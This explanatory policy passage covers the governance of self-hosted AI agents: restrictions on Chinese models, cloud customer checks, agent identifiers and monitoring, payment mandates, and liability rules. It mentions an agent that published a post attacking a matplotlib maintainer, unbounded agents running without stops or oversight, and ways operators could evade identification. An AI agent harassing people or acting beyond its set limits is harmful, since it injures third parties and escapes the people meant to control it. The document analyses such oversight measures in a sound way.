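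An American export control can't stop a model that comes from China, so the House committees propose restricting its use in the United States. Their November 2026 report makes 12 recommendations, none of which is law. Smalley lists several of the main ones. Congress would support an American open-weight programme, and the government would evaluate Chinese models systematically. Federal contractors couldn't use Chinese models for government work, and operators of critical infrastructure couldn't use them for sensitive functions. Bot Mutiny adds that the ban on federal use would have a narrow waiver process.

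The committees also want a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. With such a list, a buyer of Cursor would have known that its Composer 2 model was built on a Moonshot model. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), Congress was advancing a bill in September with similar aims, which would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

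These proposals sort models by country, which may be sensible for preventing espionage or dependence on a rival but does little to limit agents. If a power company replaced Qwen with Amazon's Ergo and changed nothing else, its agent would keep the same tools and budget, and still have nothing to stop it and no provider watching it.

### Do cloud companies have to know their customers?

A deployer who can't afford a server has to rent one, which gives cloud companies a chance to check the deployer's identity. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American companies that rent out computing verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do (Justia, 2024). According to Blank Rome's *US Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*, the companies and their foreign resellers would also have to report foreigners who train large AI models that could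 help with cyberattacks. The department could restrict access for particular people or countries.

The rule appears never to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, written in 2026, describes the final rule as still to come and predicts that companies will get a year to comply once it appears. VOVE ID sells identity checks, so it has an interest in persuading companies to prepare. In January 2025, Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's order on AI, one of the two executive orders behind the proposal.

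Export controls have also introduced some checks. VOVE ID reports that by January 2026 the department had made customer checks a condition of some export licences for advanced AI chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that these controls have also expanded to cover remote cloud computing. Both measures are mainly meant to keep computing power from foreign rivals.

The 2024 proposal would miss most self-hosted agents even if it became final. It requires identity checks only for foreigners, so an American could rent a server without one. Its reporting duty covers training a large model, but someone who downloads GLM-5.3 doesn't need to train anything. A determined deployer could also rent through an intermediary, as the attacker in South Korea probably did to get access to DeepSeek, or run a smaller model on a gaming graphics card.

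Identity checks by cloud companies would still help after an attack. If investigators traced an agent to a rented server, the cloud company could tell them who paid for the server. The risk of being identified might deter deployers with a reputation or assets to lose, and the checks would make careless deployers easier to contact when their agents misbehave.

Looking for suspicious patterns of use would be much less reliable. Suppose one in every 1,000 customers with a constantly busy server runs a harmful unbounded agent, and a detector flags 90% of those agents and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 customers, it flags about 51, and at most one of them runs a harmful agent, so fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct. Customer-support systems such as Airbnb's are also busy day and night, and a cloud company can't see from outside that they have limits.

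### What can websites and payment companies check?

An agent's actions reach other people mainly through services. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three measures that could help outsiders learn where agents are used, for what purpose and by whom. An agent identifier lets people and systems recognize that they are dealing with an agent, and could also identify who is responsible for it. Real-time monitoring checks for problems while the agent runs. Activity logs record what the agent did so that someone can investigate later.

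All three measures are easiest to apply when one company runs the agents for many users. Chan and colleagues also discuss decentralised deployment, in which users run agents themselves and could leave the measures out. They suggest involving companies that these users still need. A cloud company could require monitoring or logs from anyone using large amounts of computing, and a website or other service could refuse agents that don't carry an identifier. Chan and colleagues also warn that these measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power, since whoever collects the records learns a lot about other people's business.

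Websites can already identify agents using existing technology. In one approach, the agent's operator signs each request with a secret digital key, and the website checks the signature against a matching public key. The internet company Cloudflare supports a system of this kind. The signature shows that a request came from the holder of a particular key, and an agent running on GLM-5.3 can use one as easily as an agent running on Claude. If an agent misbehaves, the site can block its key.

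An identifier works best for operators who want their agents recognised. A dishonest operator can leave it out and have the agent behave like a person using a browser. The website then has to either tell agents and people apart, which gets harder as agents improve, or ask everyone to prove who they are, which would burden millions of people to catch a few agents.

Some companies are choosing to block agents entirely. The Record reported on 12 November 2026 that United Airlines would block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats. With a complete block, a company doesn't have to judge each agent, but it also stops harmless ones, such as an agent that checks a fare once a day for its owner.

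Services can set limits without knowing anything about the agent. If an email company allows each account 500 messages a day, an agent needs 2,000 accounts to send a million messages in a day. If each account requires a different phone number, the agent also needs 2,000 phone numbers. The limit applies to people, bounded agents and unbounded agents, whatever the deployer claims. It helps most against spam and other harms that need volume, but does little against an intruder who needs only one account.

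Payment companies can go further because they can both see and enforce a spending limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a user sign a digital "mandate" that states what an agent may buy, with conditions such as a maximum price. The mandate is sent with the payment, so the other companies involved can check the purchase against it. For the restocking firm, a mandate could record the $2,000 weekly limit in a form that outsiders can verify, which no AI provider could do. A payment company that received an order without any limit would have some reason to question it.

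This covers only one of the limits that matter. MJ Rathbun, the agent that published a post attacking the matplotlib maintainer, needed no money to do so. GitHub could have suspended the agent's account, but the agent could still have published on the blog, which was separate. An agent with stolen card details or cryptocurrency could also avoid mandates.

### Who is responsible for the agent?

Most laws on harm apply regardless of which model caused it. Hacking and fraud are crimes whether the agent runs on Claude or on a copy of GLM-5.3 on someone's own hardware, and a business is generally responsible for the systems it uses to deal with the public. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had been misled about discounted fares by the chatbot on its website. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible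 for its own actions.

California has since adopted a similar rule. From January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. An operator who wrote "you respond, dont ask me" to an agent could not use the agent's independence as a defence, although a victim would still have to prove the rest of the case.

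From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products will also require member states to let people claim compensation for damage from defective software, including AI. The rules exempt open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but not a company that builds such software into a product it sells. A firm that sells an agent built on a free model may therefore be liable for a fault in the model, even if the victim can't sue the model's developer.

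A regulator can also require limits before anyone gets hurt. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use AI for high-risk purposes, such as hiring or lending, must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties apply whether the model is open-weight or closed. They were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Because they depend on what the system is used for, they probably wouldn't cover the restocking agent, with or without its limits.

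Duties on deployers are the only measure here that can fully separate bounded agents from unbounded ones. An inspector with legal authority can test the card's cap, ask the manager about the approvals and check that the one-hour stop works. Inspections take time and require somebody to know that the agent exists, so they suit banks and hospitals, which regulators already visit, much better than a hobbyist with a gaming GPU.

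Liability reaches more deployers because it doesn't require an inspector, but how well it deters them depends on whether victims can find them. Suppose an agent without a stop has a 1% chance each year of doing $1 million of damage, and adding the stop costs $500 a year. The expected damage is $10,000 a year, so the stop is worthwhile for society. If victims trace and successfully sue the deployer 10% of the time, the deployer's own expected cost is $1,000, which is still enough to justify adding the stop. If they succeed only 2% of the time, that cost falls to $200, and a selfish deployer leaves the stop out. A deployer with only $50,000 to lose has an expected cost of at most $50, so it would leave the stop out in both cases.

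Companies with a registered address and a bank account are fairly easy to sue, but MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous even after voluntarily coming forward. Agent identifiers and identity checks at cloud companies could make such operators easier to trace. If these measures raised the share of successful claims from 2% to 10%, a deployer with enough to lose would again save money by adding the stop, even though no cloud company can see whether it is there.
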